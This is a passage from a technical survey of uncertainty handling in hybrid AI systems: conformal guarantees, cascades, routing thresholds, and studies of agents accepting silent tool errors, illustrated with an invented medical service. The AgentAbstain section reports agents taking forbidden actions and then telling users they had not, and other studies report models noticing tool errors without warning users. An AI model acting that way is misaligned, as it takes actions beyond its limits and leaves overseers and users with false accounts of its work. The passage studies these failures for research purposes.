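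Kotte found that this minimum often rules out strict targets. The largest model tested, with 72 billion parameters, had an error of 24% when picking out names in one collection of texts, so it would have to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs to meet a 10% target. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the most sensitive of three bounds could certify only 80, all of which met their targets on the test data in the main run.

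### Passing requests to a larger model

A small language model can fall back on a larger one. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses the size of the prediction set to decide when to pass on a multiple-choice question. The small model answers each question 16 times, and an option's score is one minus its share of the answers. If A gets ten answers, B four, and C and D one each, their scores are 0.38, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. A cutoff of 0.5 leaves only A in the set, so the system accepts it. A cutoff of 0.8 leaves both A and B, so the question goes to the larger model.

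If each of *K* models has an error allowance of *α*, the chance that the cascade accepts a wrong answer is at most *Kα*. With two models and an allowance of 10%, the limit is 20%. In tests on eight benchmarks with Llama models, the final set missed the correct answer most often on medical exam questions, at 13%. This is above the 10% allowance for one model but within the 20% limit.

Dou and colleagues also compared the cascade with ordinary confidence thresholds across 72 pairings of model family and benchmark. The cascade was more accurate on 49 and less accurate on 17, although they chose the best settings for both methods using the test results. The savings varied widely. At one fixed setting, the small Llama model answered 96% of the questions in a reading test itself, but none in a set of graduate-level science questions. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) reports that an earlier cascade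 with an accuracy guarantee reduced use of the strongest model by up to 82.5%.

A guarantee for the whole cascade doesn't show which model causes the errors. Sun and colleagues therefore give each model its own share of the error allowance and check it on separate data. The shares add up exactly because at most one model accepts each request. This lowered the proportion of requests with an accepted wrong answer by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points compared with a single system-wide allowance. But the comparison used an allowance of 45% of all requests, which is far too loose for a medical service.

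Free text has no fixed list of options from which to form a set. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes two methods for this case. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues have the system abstain when several sampled answers are too dissimilar, and bound the rate of hallucination. Mohri and Hashimoto remove individual claims from an answer so that the rest is factual with a chosen probability.

### Groups that an average hides

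Suppose the eye specialist receives 3,000 pictures a day, and its prediction sets contain the correct grade 95% of the time. One clinic supplies 150 of the pictures. The sets could miss the correct grade for 75 of these and for 75 of the other 2,850. The total would be 150 misses, the 5% that the guarantee allows, but the sets would contain the correct grade only half the time for that clinic and about 97% of the time elsewhere.

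Engineers can give each group its own guarantee by calculating a separate cutoff for it, if they have enough labelled cases from every group. With a 5% allowance, the formula gives no usable cutoff for fewer than 19 cases, and with exactly 19 the cutoff is the group's highest score. The system must also be able to tell which group a new request belongs to. It can do this for a clinic named in the request, but not for an undiagnosed disease. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible without stronger assumptions.

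### When new data differ from the calibration data

All of these guarantees depend on new requests resembling the calibration cases. If a clinic buys a new camera or a patient has an unfamiliar disease, the old scores no longer show where the new score is likely to rank, so the guarantee lapses just when a specialist leaves its domain. Several versions of conformal prediction are designed to handle such changes, but each needs additional information about the change.

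Weighted conformal prediction adjusts for a known change in the mix of inputs. It weights each calibration case by how common such inputs are now, divided by how common they were during calibration. If half the calibration pictures came from an old camera that now takes 10% of pictures, each calibration picture from that camera gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each one from the newer camera gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Engineers must know both proportions, and the correct grade for a given picture must not have changed. The method cannot help with a camera that is missing from the calibration data, because there are no cases to weight more heavily.

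For gradual drift, engineers can give recent cases more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates state the price: the guaranteed share of correct sets falls by at most

2 · Σ *w*_i *ε*_i

where *w*_i is the weight of case *i*, as a share of the total, and *ε*_i measures from 0 to 1 how much the data have changed since then. If every *ε*_i is 0.02, a 90% guarantee becomes at least 86%. Nobody knows these values exactly, so engineers have to guess how fast the data are drifting. Discounting old cases also leaves fewer to rely on, which makes the cutoff less stable.

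Adaptive methods need no estimate of the change. After each request, they adjust the threshold *τ*:

*τ*_new = *τ*_old + *γ*(*α* − *e*)

Here *e* is 1 after a wrong answer and 0 after a correct answer or an abstention, and *γ* sets the step size. With *γ* = 0.01 and *α* = 10%, each wrong answer lowers the threshold by 0.009 and every other request raises it by 0.001. The threshold therefore settles where about one request in ten ends in a wrong answer. This again limits errors among all requests, not selective risk. It also requires prompt feedback on whether each answer was right. In the medical service, a false reassurance might not be discovered until the patient's next scan a year later.

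Kotte tested fixed and adaptive thresholds with a target error rate of 10% among answered requests. When the data changed gradually within a dataset, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 cases and adaptive ones in only one. When the data changed abruptly because the models moved to a different dataset, both kinds missed it in 14 of 16 cases, and none of the seven step sizes tried for the adaptive thresholds helped. The models' error rates on the new datasets were at least 40%, so even a perfect monitor would have had to decline at least a third of requests to meet the target.

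A third method met the target in all 16 cases because it also received the correct answers to requests it had declined. Kotte proved that no method can guarantee meeting the target under arbitrary change if it answers some requests and gets feedback only on those. Nurses read the pictures that the medical service declines, so engineers could collect some of the missing feedback by comparing the nurses' readings with the specialist's unsent answers.

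### Thresholds for unexpected threats

Engineers often choose a threshold using examples of some problems, such as blurred pictures, and hope it will also work for others. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* with 24 monitors, one for each combination of three image collections, two neural networks and four scores. They tested each monitor against nine threats: three sets of new classes, three changes in appearance and three kinds of adversarial attack. The monitors had to reject wrong answers, whether or not the picture was unfamiliar.

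For each threat, the researchers chose the threshold using four different sets of examples:

- familiar pictures only
- familiar pictures and the threat that the monitor would face
- familiar pictures and the other eight threats
- familiar pictures and all nine threats

Thresholds worked best when they were chosen using examples of the threat the system would later face. Without those examples, performance fell, and adding examples of the other eight threats did not make up for the loss. Adding unrelated threats even weakened thresholds chosen with the right examples, because it diluted those examples. When the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend using only familiar pictures and choosing the threshold that best balances the detection rate against false alarms.

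One example, which the researchers selected for its large differences, shows how much a monitor's results can depend on the threshold. With a threshold set from familiar pictures alone, the monitor caught 91% of wrong answers, with a false-alarm rate of 32%. When the researchers also used the eight unrelated threats to set the threshold, it caught only 61%, with a false-alarm rate of 16%. The monitor's AUROC was 0.85 with both thresholds. Some of those threats had produced high scores for pictures that the network still classified correctly, which raised the threshold.

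The researchers first chose the threshold that maximised F1, a common measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 experiments, this set the threshold so low that the monitor rejected every picture. They corrected the problem by balancing the numbers of right and wrong answers in the examples, or by using a measure that doesn't depend on those numbers.

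The study covers only small pictures and four scores, but its results cast doubt on evaluations that tune and test a monitor on the same kind of threat. Dang and colleagues suggest that examples from a narrower family of threats might carry over better, but they did not test this. For the eye specialist, that could mean choosing a threshold using several kinds of camera fault and then testing it on a different kind.

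## How a router recognises that no specialist fits

A router that sends each request to the highest-scoring specialist chooses one even when none is suitable, as with the photograph of the child's sore throat in the hypothetical medical service. To abstain, the router must also check whether the best match is good enough.

Lee (2026), in *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not*, measured how much it helps for a router to check separately whether any action fits a request. The test used a catalogue of 70 actions an assistant could carry out on a device, and 600 requests Lee wrote in Korean and English. For 150 of the requests, the assistant should have passed the task to a server. A router that ranked actions by the short letter sequences they shared with the request sent 134 of those 150 to a local action. Adding the separate check cut the number to 12. Such mistakes can do harm, since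 51 of the 70 actions change something on the device.

The router's ranking scores were a poor basis for detecting requests with no right action. The router found the right action for 162 of 164 requests that used the catalogue's vocabulary, but for only 85 of 166 paraphrases. A paraphrase shares few letter sequences with the right action's description, so its scores look much like those of a request with no right action. A classifier based mainly on these scores separated the two with an AUROC of 0.70. A small language model that compares meanings reached 0.81.

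### The gap between the best score and the median

Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, developed a router whose threshold depends on the number of specialists, *K*. Each specialist has a description of 40 to 60 words. For each request, the router takes three steps:

1. A pretrained text-matching model scores how well the request fits each description.
2. The router subtracts the median score from the highest score to get the gap, *g*.
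3. If the gap exceeds the threshold *T*(*K*), the router chooses the top specialist. Otherwise it sends the request to the fallback.

The two formulas are

*g* = max *s*_i − median *s*_i

*T*(*K*) = *c*₀ + *c*₁ ln *K*

where *s*_i is the score of specialist *i*, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants for a particular text-matching model.

Suppose a patient of the invented service asks in writing whether diabetes has damaged her retina. The scores are 0.71 for eye scans, 0.38 for drug interactions and 0.33 for skin, so the gap between the top two is 0.71 − 0.38 = 0.33. A parent's question about a sore throat scores 0.41 for skin, 0.37 for drug interactions and 0.35 for eye scans, a gap of 0.04. If both constants are 0.05, the threshold is 0.05 + 0.05 × ln 3 ≈ 0.105, so the first question goes to the eye specialist and the second to a nurse.

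Subtracting the median cancels anything that raises all the scores together, such as medical vocabulary that every description shares. But in a small pool, it can make the router abstain when two specialists both fit. A question about a rash near the eye might score 0.65 for skin, 0.62 for eye scans and 0.30 for drug interactions. The median is the second-highest score, so the gap is 0.03 and the router abstains. Srun and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that each request belongs to one specialist or to none.

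### Fitting the constants from off-topic requests

Engineers can fit *c*₀ and *c*₁ using only the specialists' descriptions and a set of off-topic requests, which belong to no specialist. Srun and colleagues used 100 such requests and 14 specialists, each covering one academic subject. They formed every possible group of three to eight specialists, including 364 groups of three. For each group, they computed the gap for all 100 requests and found the value that 90% of the gaps fell below. They averaged these values over all groups of the same size, then fitted the curve to the six averages.

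The fit needs no labelled examples of the requests each specialist should receive. When engineers add a specialist, they write a description and increase *K*. Srun and colleagues did use labelled requests to check their 90% cutoff. A 95% cutoff balanced the two kinds of error slightly better but turned away more requests that a specialist could have handled.

### Why the threshold has to rise

Each new specialist gives an off-topic request another chance of a high score by coincidence. A simplified model, meant only as an illustration, shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose the *K* scores are independent and share one cutoff, which wrongly admits 10% of off-topic requests when *K* = 3. Each score then stays below the cutoff with probability 0.9^(1/3) ≈ 0.965. With 14 specialists, the share of off-topic requests wrongly admitted is

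1 − 0.9^(14/3) ≈ 0.39

or 39%, although neither the cutoff nor the requests have changed. If the invented service received 500 off-topic questions a day and grew from three specialists to 14, the number reaching a specialist would rise from 50 to about 194.

The same model suggests why the threshold might grow with ln *K*. Suppose the chance that one off-topic score exceeds a cutoff *t* is e^(−*t*/*b*), where *b* measures how widely the scores spread. The chance that at least one of *K* scores exceeds *t* is then roughly *K* e^(−*t*/*b*), provided it is small. To hold it at a chosen share *a*, the cutoff must be

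*t* = *b* ln(1/*a*) + *b* ln *K*

This has the same form as *T*(*K*). Going from three specialists to six raises the cutoff by as much as going from six to 12.

Srun and colleagues chose the logarithm as a simple description of their measurements. They did not derive their formula from a model that assumes independent scores, and real scores are not independent. For all 14 text-matching models they tried, the cutoffs lay close to a logarithmic curve between three and eight specialists. They did not compare it with other curves.

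### Results with 14 specialists

Srun and colleagues tested the router on 100 questions for each subject, from abstract algebra to prehistory, and on 300 off-topic requests, half of them from bank customers. They compared the adaptive threshold with one set at three specialists and never changed. The table gives the results for three text-matching models with 14 specialists. Specialist recall is the share of subject questions that reached the right specialist.

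| Text-matching model | Off-topic rejected, fixed | Off-topic rejected, adaptive | Specialist recall, fixed | Specialist recall, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 32% | 72% | 73% | 68% |
| Reason-ModernColBERT | 66% | 94% | 72% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B | 46% | 81% | 83% | 82% |

The fixed threshold let 34–68% of off-topic requests through to a specialist. The adaptive threshold raised the off-topic rejection rate by 28 to 40 percentage points and lowered specialist recall by 1 to 5 points, in a pool with well over the three to eight specialists used in the fit.

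Engineers who watched only overall accuracy could easily have missed the problem. The test contained 1,400 subject questions and 300 off-topic requests, so accuracy differed by just 2 to 5 points between the two thresholds.

The adaptive threshold did not fully hold its intended level either. It was meant to admit about 10% of off-topic requests, but with bge-large-en-v1.5 it admitted 28%. Most of that loss came when adding marketing and sociology raised the number of specialists from 10 to 12, and rejection fell from 89% to 73%. Some of the bank customers' questions may have resembled the description of marketing. If so, the loss was due to the new specialist's subject, and a formula that depends only on *K* cannot adjust for that.

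The off-topic requests were also easy to recognise. A question about a bank card has little in common with astronomy or anatomy, but a physics question might look very much like an astronomy one. The results therefore provide little evidence about requests that fall just outside a specialist's subject, which are probably the harder cases for a medical service.

### Language models as routers

A language model can decide in one step whether any specialist fits and, if so, which one. Srun and colleagues gave six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a prompt containing the request and descriptions of all the specialists. Each model had to name one specialist or answer −1 if none fitted.

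The best language model, Qwen3 32B, handled 87% of all requests correctly with 14 specialists. The best text-matching model, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, reached 82% while running about 30 times faster and using about a thirtieth of the energy. The language models differed widely in how often they abstained. Llama 3.1 8B sent only 26% of off-topic requests to the fallback and Qwen2.5 14B about 60%, while every text-matching model with the adaptive threshold exceeded 70%. Phi-4 instead lost points because it often added an explanation to its answer when it had few specialists to choose from, and the test counted those answers as wrong.

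These were fairly small models tested with a single prompt, and the leading models of late 2026 may do much better. Still, longer lists have also hurt language models' performance in earlier studies. *Beyond the Known* (2024) found that ChatGPT was best at spotting out-of-scope requests when it had five categories to choose from, and mistook more of them for familiar ones as the list grew. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024), a longer list harmed detection of out-of-scope requests more than accuracy on valid ones.

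### Medical specialties and the limit of a single threshold

Srun and colleagues also tried the router on medical exam questions from nine specialties, including ophthalmology, dermatology and radiology, using the constants they had fitted on the academic subjects. The off-topic questions covered American history, algebra, business ethics and marketing.

With all nine specialties, the six text-matching models in this test rejected 74–99% of off-topic questions. But they sent only 36–66% of the medical questions to the right specialty, compared with 79% for Qwen3 32B. Srun and colleagues link the low figures to overlap between specialties. For example, a question about an infected eye could belong to ophthalmology or microbiology. Refitting the constants on medical data made little difference for four of the six models. For bge-large-en-v1.5, the old constants were too strict and lowered specialist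 recall by about 13 points.

Adjusting the threshold becomes less effective as the pool grows, because the gaps for off-topic requests move closer to the gaps for requests that a specialist could handle. Once the two sets of gaps overlap heavily, raising the threshold turns away valid requests and lowering it admits off-topic ones. Srun and colleagues expect this to happen at some pool size, but they tested no more than 14 specialists and could not determine that size.

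They suggest routing in stages, so that each decision involves only a few candidates. The router in a larger medical service might first choose between images and medicines and then, for an image, between the eye and skin specialists. Nobody has tested this version of their router, and a wrong choice at the first stage would rule out the right specialist.

Srun and colleagues argue against the simpler approach of writing a description for the fallback and letting it compete with the specialists, because the description would have to cover everything the specialists don't. Classifiers with an extra class for "anything else" have the same problem.

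### Asking a language model only about doubtful requests

A system can also combine a fast classifier with a slower language model. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, built such a method around a commercial dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of user interactions a day. The system assigns each message to an intent, meaning a type of request that it can handle. The method works in three steps:

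1. A small classifier ranks the intents.
2. A monitor measures how poorly the message's features can be rebuilt from those of the training messages, which is similar to a distance score.
3. If that error is below a threshold, the classifier's first choice stands. Otherwise, a language model with 8 billion parameters reads the message and descriptions of the top three intents, then chooses one or declares the message out of scope.

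Zaera and colleagues did not need to collect out-of-scope messages to train the language model to abstain. They paired ordinary messages with three wrong intents and trained the model to answer "out of scope". The medical service could do the same by showing the model a question about a rash, offering it only specialists in eyes, drugs and teeth, and training it to decline.

They tested the method on messages from real users, which they had labelled by hand. When every message went to the language model, the training raised the share of out-of-scope messages it caught from 40% to 70%. Only 51% of the messages it flagged were actually out of scope, about the same as before training. These false alarms take up time if the fallback is a nurse, who can still answer a valid question. But if the system refuses flagged messages, about half of the people it turns away have asked for something it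 could have done.

Sending every message to the language model worked no better than sending only the doubtful ones. The overall F1 score was 0.850 when every message was sent and between 0.852 and 0.857 at the three thresholds tested for sending only doubtful messages.

The language model can reject only the messages that the first stage passes to it. On three public collections of chatbot messages, the most cautious threshold passed 96–98% of out-of-scope messages to the language model, while the least cautious passed 70–84%. The first stage automatically assigned an intent to the rest.

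Showing the language model only three candidates probably helps it abstain. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that every language model it tested detected out-of-scope requests better with a shorter list. However, if the classifier ranks the right intent fourth, the language model cannot choose it and may declare a valid message out of scope.

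### "Experts" inside a single model

Many large language models contain routers of their own. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers hold many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, uses four of the 32 experts in a layer. The router always picks the same number of experts, so it cannot abstain.

The experts and their router learn together while the whole model learns to predict text. Developers do not assign subjects to experts, although the name "expert" suggests that one handles medicine and another law. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined what the experts in two such models respond to. For each expert, they found the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose that expert, and grouped those features by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject would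 have all 20 in a single group. In gpt-oss-20b, the average was 11.3 groups, while random assignment would give about 16.6. One expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that subjects that seldom appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. The second is that developers usually train the router to use all experts about equally, so when a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts.

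*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a small group of experts received most of the routing weight across nine subject areas in three models. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that the router applies a linear formula to the model's internal representation of a token. Tokens with similar representations therefore go to similar experts, even if a person would put them under different subjects.

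Some experts have recognisable roles. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes one that responds to legal and patent citations, and others that handle grammar or parts of words. Lasy and colleagues reply that such findings show one thing an expert does, which may be a small part of its function. In either case, engineers cannot infer from the choice of experts that a model is competent to answer a medical question.

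### Routing uncertainty as a sign of foreign input

The internal router's uncertainty might still reveal an unfamiliar input. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that shuffling or reversing the words of ordinary text made routers less confident. Those are extreme changes, and a question from a new field is harder to detect.

In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) ran such a test on three mixture-of-experts models. They trained the models further on general science questions, then measured how well routing uncertainty separated those questions from others. The others were school science questions, which are similar to the training questions, and medical and legal questions, which are less similar.

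The simplest signal is the entropy of the router's probabilities, which is high when the router has no clear preference among experts. This can also happen with a familiar token that several experts suit equally well. Li and Wicker therefore added a small network that predicts how uncertain each expert's score is. Instead of a fixed list of scores, the router gets a bell-shaped distribution with a covariance matrix Σ, and the signal is the sum of the variances:

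*U* = tr(Σ) = *σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + … + *σ*_N²

Here *N* is the number of experts and *σ*_i² is the variance of expert *i*'s score. The table gives the AUROC of both signals for Granite, the smallest of the three models by total size.

| Signal | Easier school science | Harder school science | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the standard router | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
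| Predicted variance | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The predicted variance was clearly better on medicine and law and added only about 1% to the model's computation. It gave no improvement on the easier school questions. The pattern was the same for the other two models, with average AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.73 for the variance.

Li and Wicker also tried a network that predicts a temperature for each token, to flatten the router's probabilities when the choice is unclear. The temperature alone was barely better than chance as a signal, with an average AUROC of 0.51 on Granite, but the entropy of the flattened probabilities reached 0.74, almost as good as the variance.

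In this test, "foreign" meant different from the science questions used in the last stage of training. Earlier training probably included plenty of medicine and law, so a high variance did not necessarily mean the models would answer wrongly.

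## Whether a general model notices a specialist's wrong answer

A general model reads each specialist's result before it writes a reply, so it can catch mistakes that earlier monitors missed. In the invented medical service's mislabelled melanoma case, the general model sees both the skin specialist's label and the patient's worrying description. It also has general knowledge that a narrow specialist lacks. Researchers have tested how well language models catch such mistakes, mostly by altering a tool's result and observing how the model responds.

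### A calculator that gives wrong answers

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) points out that most methods for recovering from tool errors assume an error message will arrive. A malformed request often does produce an error message, but a trained tool, such as an object detector, can give a wrong answer without one, even when its input is good.

To test whether language models notice such silent errors, the researchers gave five models 300 short calculations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with answers from a broken calculator. The calculator replaced a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47% lower than without a calculator.

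Warning the models that the calculator could be wrong helped some of them a lot. When the models also reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. Judging the calculator's answer was easier than correcting it. When GPT-4 only had to accept or reject answers, half of which were wrong, it chose correctly 91–97% of the time. The larger models rejected most wrong answers, even to calculations they could not solve themselves. Once warned, the smaller models also rejected many correct answers.

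Errors by trained specialists were harder to judge. Sun and colleagues showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro what a simulated household robot saw, and asked them to accept or reject the output of its object detector and its action planner. The models' best F1 scores were 0.69 for judging the detector and 0.65 for judging the planner.

### Error messages and plausible wrong values

In those tests, the model judged one result at a time. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) studied agents, which are language models that carry out a task by calling tools over several steps. Six models worked on 24 simulated tasks in areas such as travel booking and file management, over 1,920 trials in total.

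In most trials, a program tampered with one tool call and left the later calls alone. Either the call timed out, the tool was missing, a parameter had a new name, or the call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number 20–60% too high or too low. Only the wrong value came without an error message. A separate language model then read the agent's next words, without knowing whether there had been a fault, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

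| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct value | 26.8% |

The three kinds of error message had almost identical rates, although they call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the presence of an error message than to the content of a result.

The last row is the baseline, and without it the agents would seem to catch nearly six in ten wrong values. They objected to more than a quarter of correct values too, so some of their objections to wrong values were probably not reactions to the error. If agents object to 26.8% of results whatever the value, a wrong value draws an objection in

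(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 44%

of the remaining cases. The same calculation for error messages gives 88%.

A general model that objects to correct results this often would also make a poor monitor. Suppose 200 of 10,000 specialist results are wrong and the general model objects at the same rates. It would flag about 118 of the wrong results and 2,626 of the correct ones, so only about one flag in 23 would mark a wrong result.

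Kraishan also compared ordinary models with reasoning variants, which reason at length in writing before they act, using one pair each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The reasoning variants noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both kinds completed the tasks about equally often. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen, and three pairs are too few to generalize about reasoning models.

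Wrong values seemed to do little damage to the tasks. In 60% of trials with a wrong value, the simulated files and bookings ended in the same state as in a fault-free run, while two fault-free runs agreed 63% of the time. But this measure doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. In the medical service, false reassurance might harm the patient without changing any record.

An instruction to check every result did not help. In a test with two Claude models, they noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Kraishan suggests that the warning in *Tools Fail* worked better because the models in that study judged a single output on request, whereas an agent has to notice the error while following a plan.

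### Passing on a result despite doubts

In Kraishan's test, an agent that notices an error but doesn't mention it is counted as having missed it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) instead measured how often wrong content reached the final answer. They gave 14 models web search for factual questions, a sub-agent (a second language model) that summarised documents, and a program that ran code for arithmetic. They replaced the relevant part of each tool's result with a plausible error, such as a former German chancellor's name instead of the current one's.

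The second column of the table shows how often models adopted the error. The third covers only the questions that a model usually answered correctly without the tool. The last two columns come from a test of six models, with and without an instruction to verify conflicting results through further tool calls.

| Tool | Error adopted | Error adopted over a known answer | Six models, no instruction | Six models, told to verify |
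|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% | 75.4% | 70.0% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% | 39.0% | 35.2% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% | 40.2% | 30.4% |

A high rate in the second column is partly excusable, because people give models tools to supply what the models don't know. That excuse does not apply to the third column. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results. Models adopted unrelated values, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, about 13% of the time.

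The adoption rate with the code tool ranged from 5% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60% for GPT-5.4-nano. The highest average, 95%, came from a harder test in which a sub-agent read a long document and the model saw only the sub-agent's report. The general model in the medical service is in a similar position if it receives the eye specialist's record without the photograph.

Many models passed on errors that they had apparently noticed. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. When these models gave a wrong result from the code tool as their answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and contained the correct number in 73% and 64%. Their final answers warned the user in 0% and 7% of cases. Across all 14 models, only about 4% of answers containing errors from search or code included a warning.

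Probes fitted to the activations of three models also distinguished correct from altered code results, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. A monitor that reads the reasoning or the activations might therefore catch errors that don't show in the reply. However, the tests covered only one kind of tampering, and earlier probes often failed on new kinds of data. The companies behind many leading models also provide only summaries of the reasoning.

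The two studies differ on reasoning variants. Kraishan's variants noticed fewer faults, but the two Qwen reasoning models in the later study adopted fewer errors than their ordinary counterparts with all three tools. With the code tool, the adoption rate fell from 52% to 39% for the smaller model and from 38% to 19% for the larger one. Both findings may be right, because writing about a problem is a different skill from keeping it out of the answer.

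### Larger and newer models

More capable models are not reliably more sceptical of a specialist's answers. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave small Qwen2.5 models a trained specialist that labels items in a network using their features and connections. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, agreed with the specialist 98–99% of the time, but with the answers it gave without the specialist only 17–37% of the time. Among models able to use the specialist at all, agreement with it rose with capability, from 60% to 98%. On one group of items, the model still followed the specialist, which was right 71% of the time, even though copying the labels of neighbouring items would have been right 81% of the time.

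Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer errors, though not with every tool. They also ran a smaller search test on stronger models, with one attempt at each of 90 questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the error in 49–59% of cases where they saw it. The rate was 33–40% on questions they had answered correctly without search.

Since these experiments, GPT-6.2 Astra has superseded GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5.5 has superseded Claude Opus 4.8, and DeepSeek V4 has superseded the V3 and R1 models that Kraishan used. The models in *Tools Fail* are several generations old. The exact rates may be out of date, so engineers would need to measure them again for the model their service uses.

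### Instructions and reliability labels

The instruction to verify conflicting results lowered adoption of wrong results by 4 to 10 percentage points and barely affected accuracy when the tools were right. An instruction to compare results with prior knowledge worked better for search and the sub-agent, but it made models reject some correct results, which lowered their accuracy by 3 to 4 points with those two tools.

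Labels had a smaller effect. Yang and colleagues marked altered search results as having low or high reliability and told the models to take the labels into account. On average, models adopted the error 75.4% of the time without labels, 74.9% with "High" and 70.3% with "Low". When the label was a numerical reliability score of 0.10, they still adopted it 71.5% of the time. Attaching a specialist's confidence score to its answer may therefore change little, even if the score is accurate.

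### Checking again with the same source

A second check helps only if it brings better evidence. Tao and Yin (2026) tested this in *When Tools Silently Lie* with ToxicBench, a set of tasks in which agents answer questions about small tables. For example, an agent asked which store had the highest revenue might receive the right amount with the wrong store's name. The table stays intact, so the agent can find the error by inspecting the rows.

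When the tampering happened only once, a fresh second attempt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on 118 tasks from 89% to 100%. The rate was 90% when an agent saw the first answer and was instructed to verify it. The 90% figure may be too low, since human graders rated the two methods equal on a subset of 20 tasks. The fresh attempt roughly doubled the time per task, from 17 to 36 seconds.

The fresh attempt succeeded largely because the tampering had already stopped. In one test, Tao and Yin controlled the evidence available at the second stage. All 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews of the first answer succeeded with correct evidence, but none succeeded with fully altered evidence.

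Tao and Yin then let the tampering recur at random. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent checked the result and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of those runs, every relevant check returned altered data. In each of the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, although that data may not have contained the information the agent needed.

In the medical service, running the eye specialist again on the same photograph would usually repeat the mistake, so the general model needs evidence from a different source, such as a second photograph or an independent test.

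### Knowing when not to act

A general model that notices a problem also has to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair, but a single change in the other means it should decline or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

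Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5 have since superseded them. On average, the 17 models were right on 81% of the tasks they should complete and 59% of those they should decline.

Two of the eight categories correspond closely to failures in a hybrid system. When an essential tool failed, models passed an average of 56% of pairs. When sources contradicted each other, for example when a file listed its version as 2024 and a registry listed 2025, they passed only 28%, the lowest of any category. These conflicting-evidence tasks resemble the case in which the specialist calls a mole harmless but the patient reports that it is bleeding.

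Some tasks contained a problem that an agent could discover only by using its tools. In 74% of failures on those tasks, the agent carried on after a tool result had revealed the problem, so missing the evidence was not the main cause. In 115 runs (2.6% of those where the agent should have declined), the agent took the forbidden action and then told the user that it had not. Other agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A system therefore needs to check for conflicts before it acts, and it cannot rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

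### How uncertainty disappears between components

A general model is also at a disadvantage if the specialist's output doesn't show how uncertain it was. Suppose the eye specialist gives one photograph a 98% probability of "no damage" and another a 51% probability. If it passes on only its top label, the general model receives "no damage" for both and cannot distinguish the near-tie from the clear case.

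*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for what happens when a doubtful decision is put into a neat record or a fluent sentence, and the next component accepts it because it is complete and correctly formatted. The general model can try to estimate the uncertainty again from the record, but the record leaves out the alternatives the specialist considered.

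Entropy, which measured disagreement within an ensemble earlier, can show how much is lost. Suppose the eye specialist gives "no damage" a probability of 80% and "damage" 20%. After "no damage" the general model recommends a scan in a year with a probability of 95% and a referral with 5%, and after "damage" the reverse. The overall probability of recommending a yearly scan is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

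which has an entropy of 0.78 bits. A general model that sees only "no damage" is choosing between 95% and 5%, which has an entropy of 0.29 bits. The other 0.49 bits, well over half of the total, come from the specialist and vanish at the handoff.

A single score restores part of this information. According to Shi and colleagues, it shows that a result is risky but not why, and the right response depends on the cause. For example, the system should request a new picture if a photograph is blurred, but question the patient if the request is ambiguous. In a small test with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, they could recover the model's uncertainty better from a handoff of its internal representations than from a handoff of the answer alone, a score or a written description.

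### Carrying uncertainty through several steps

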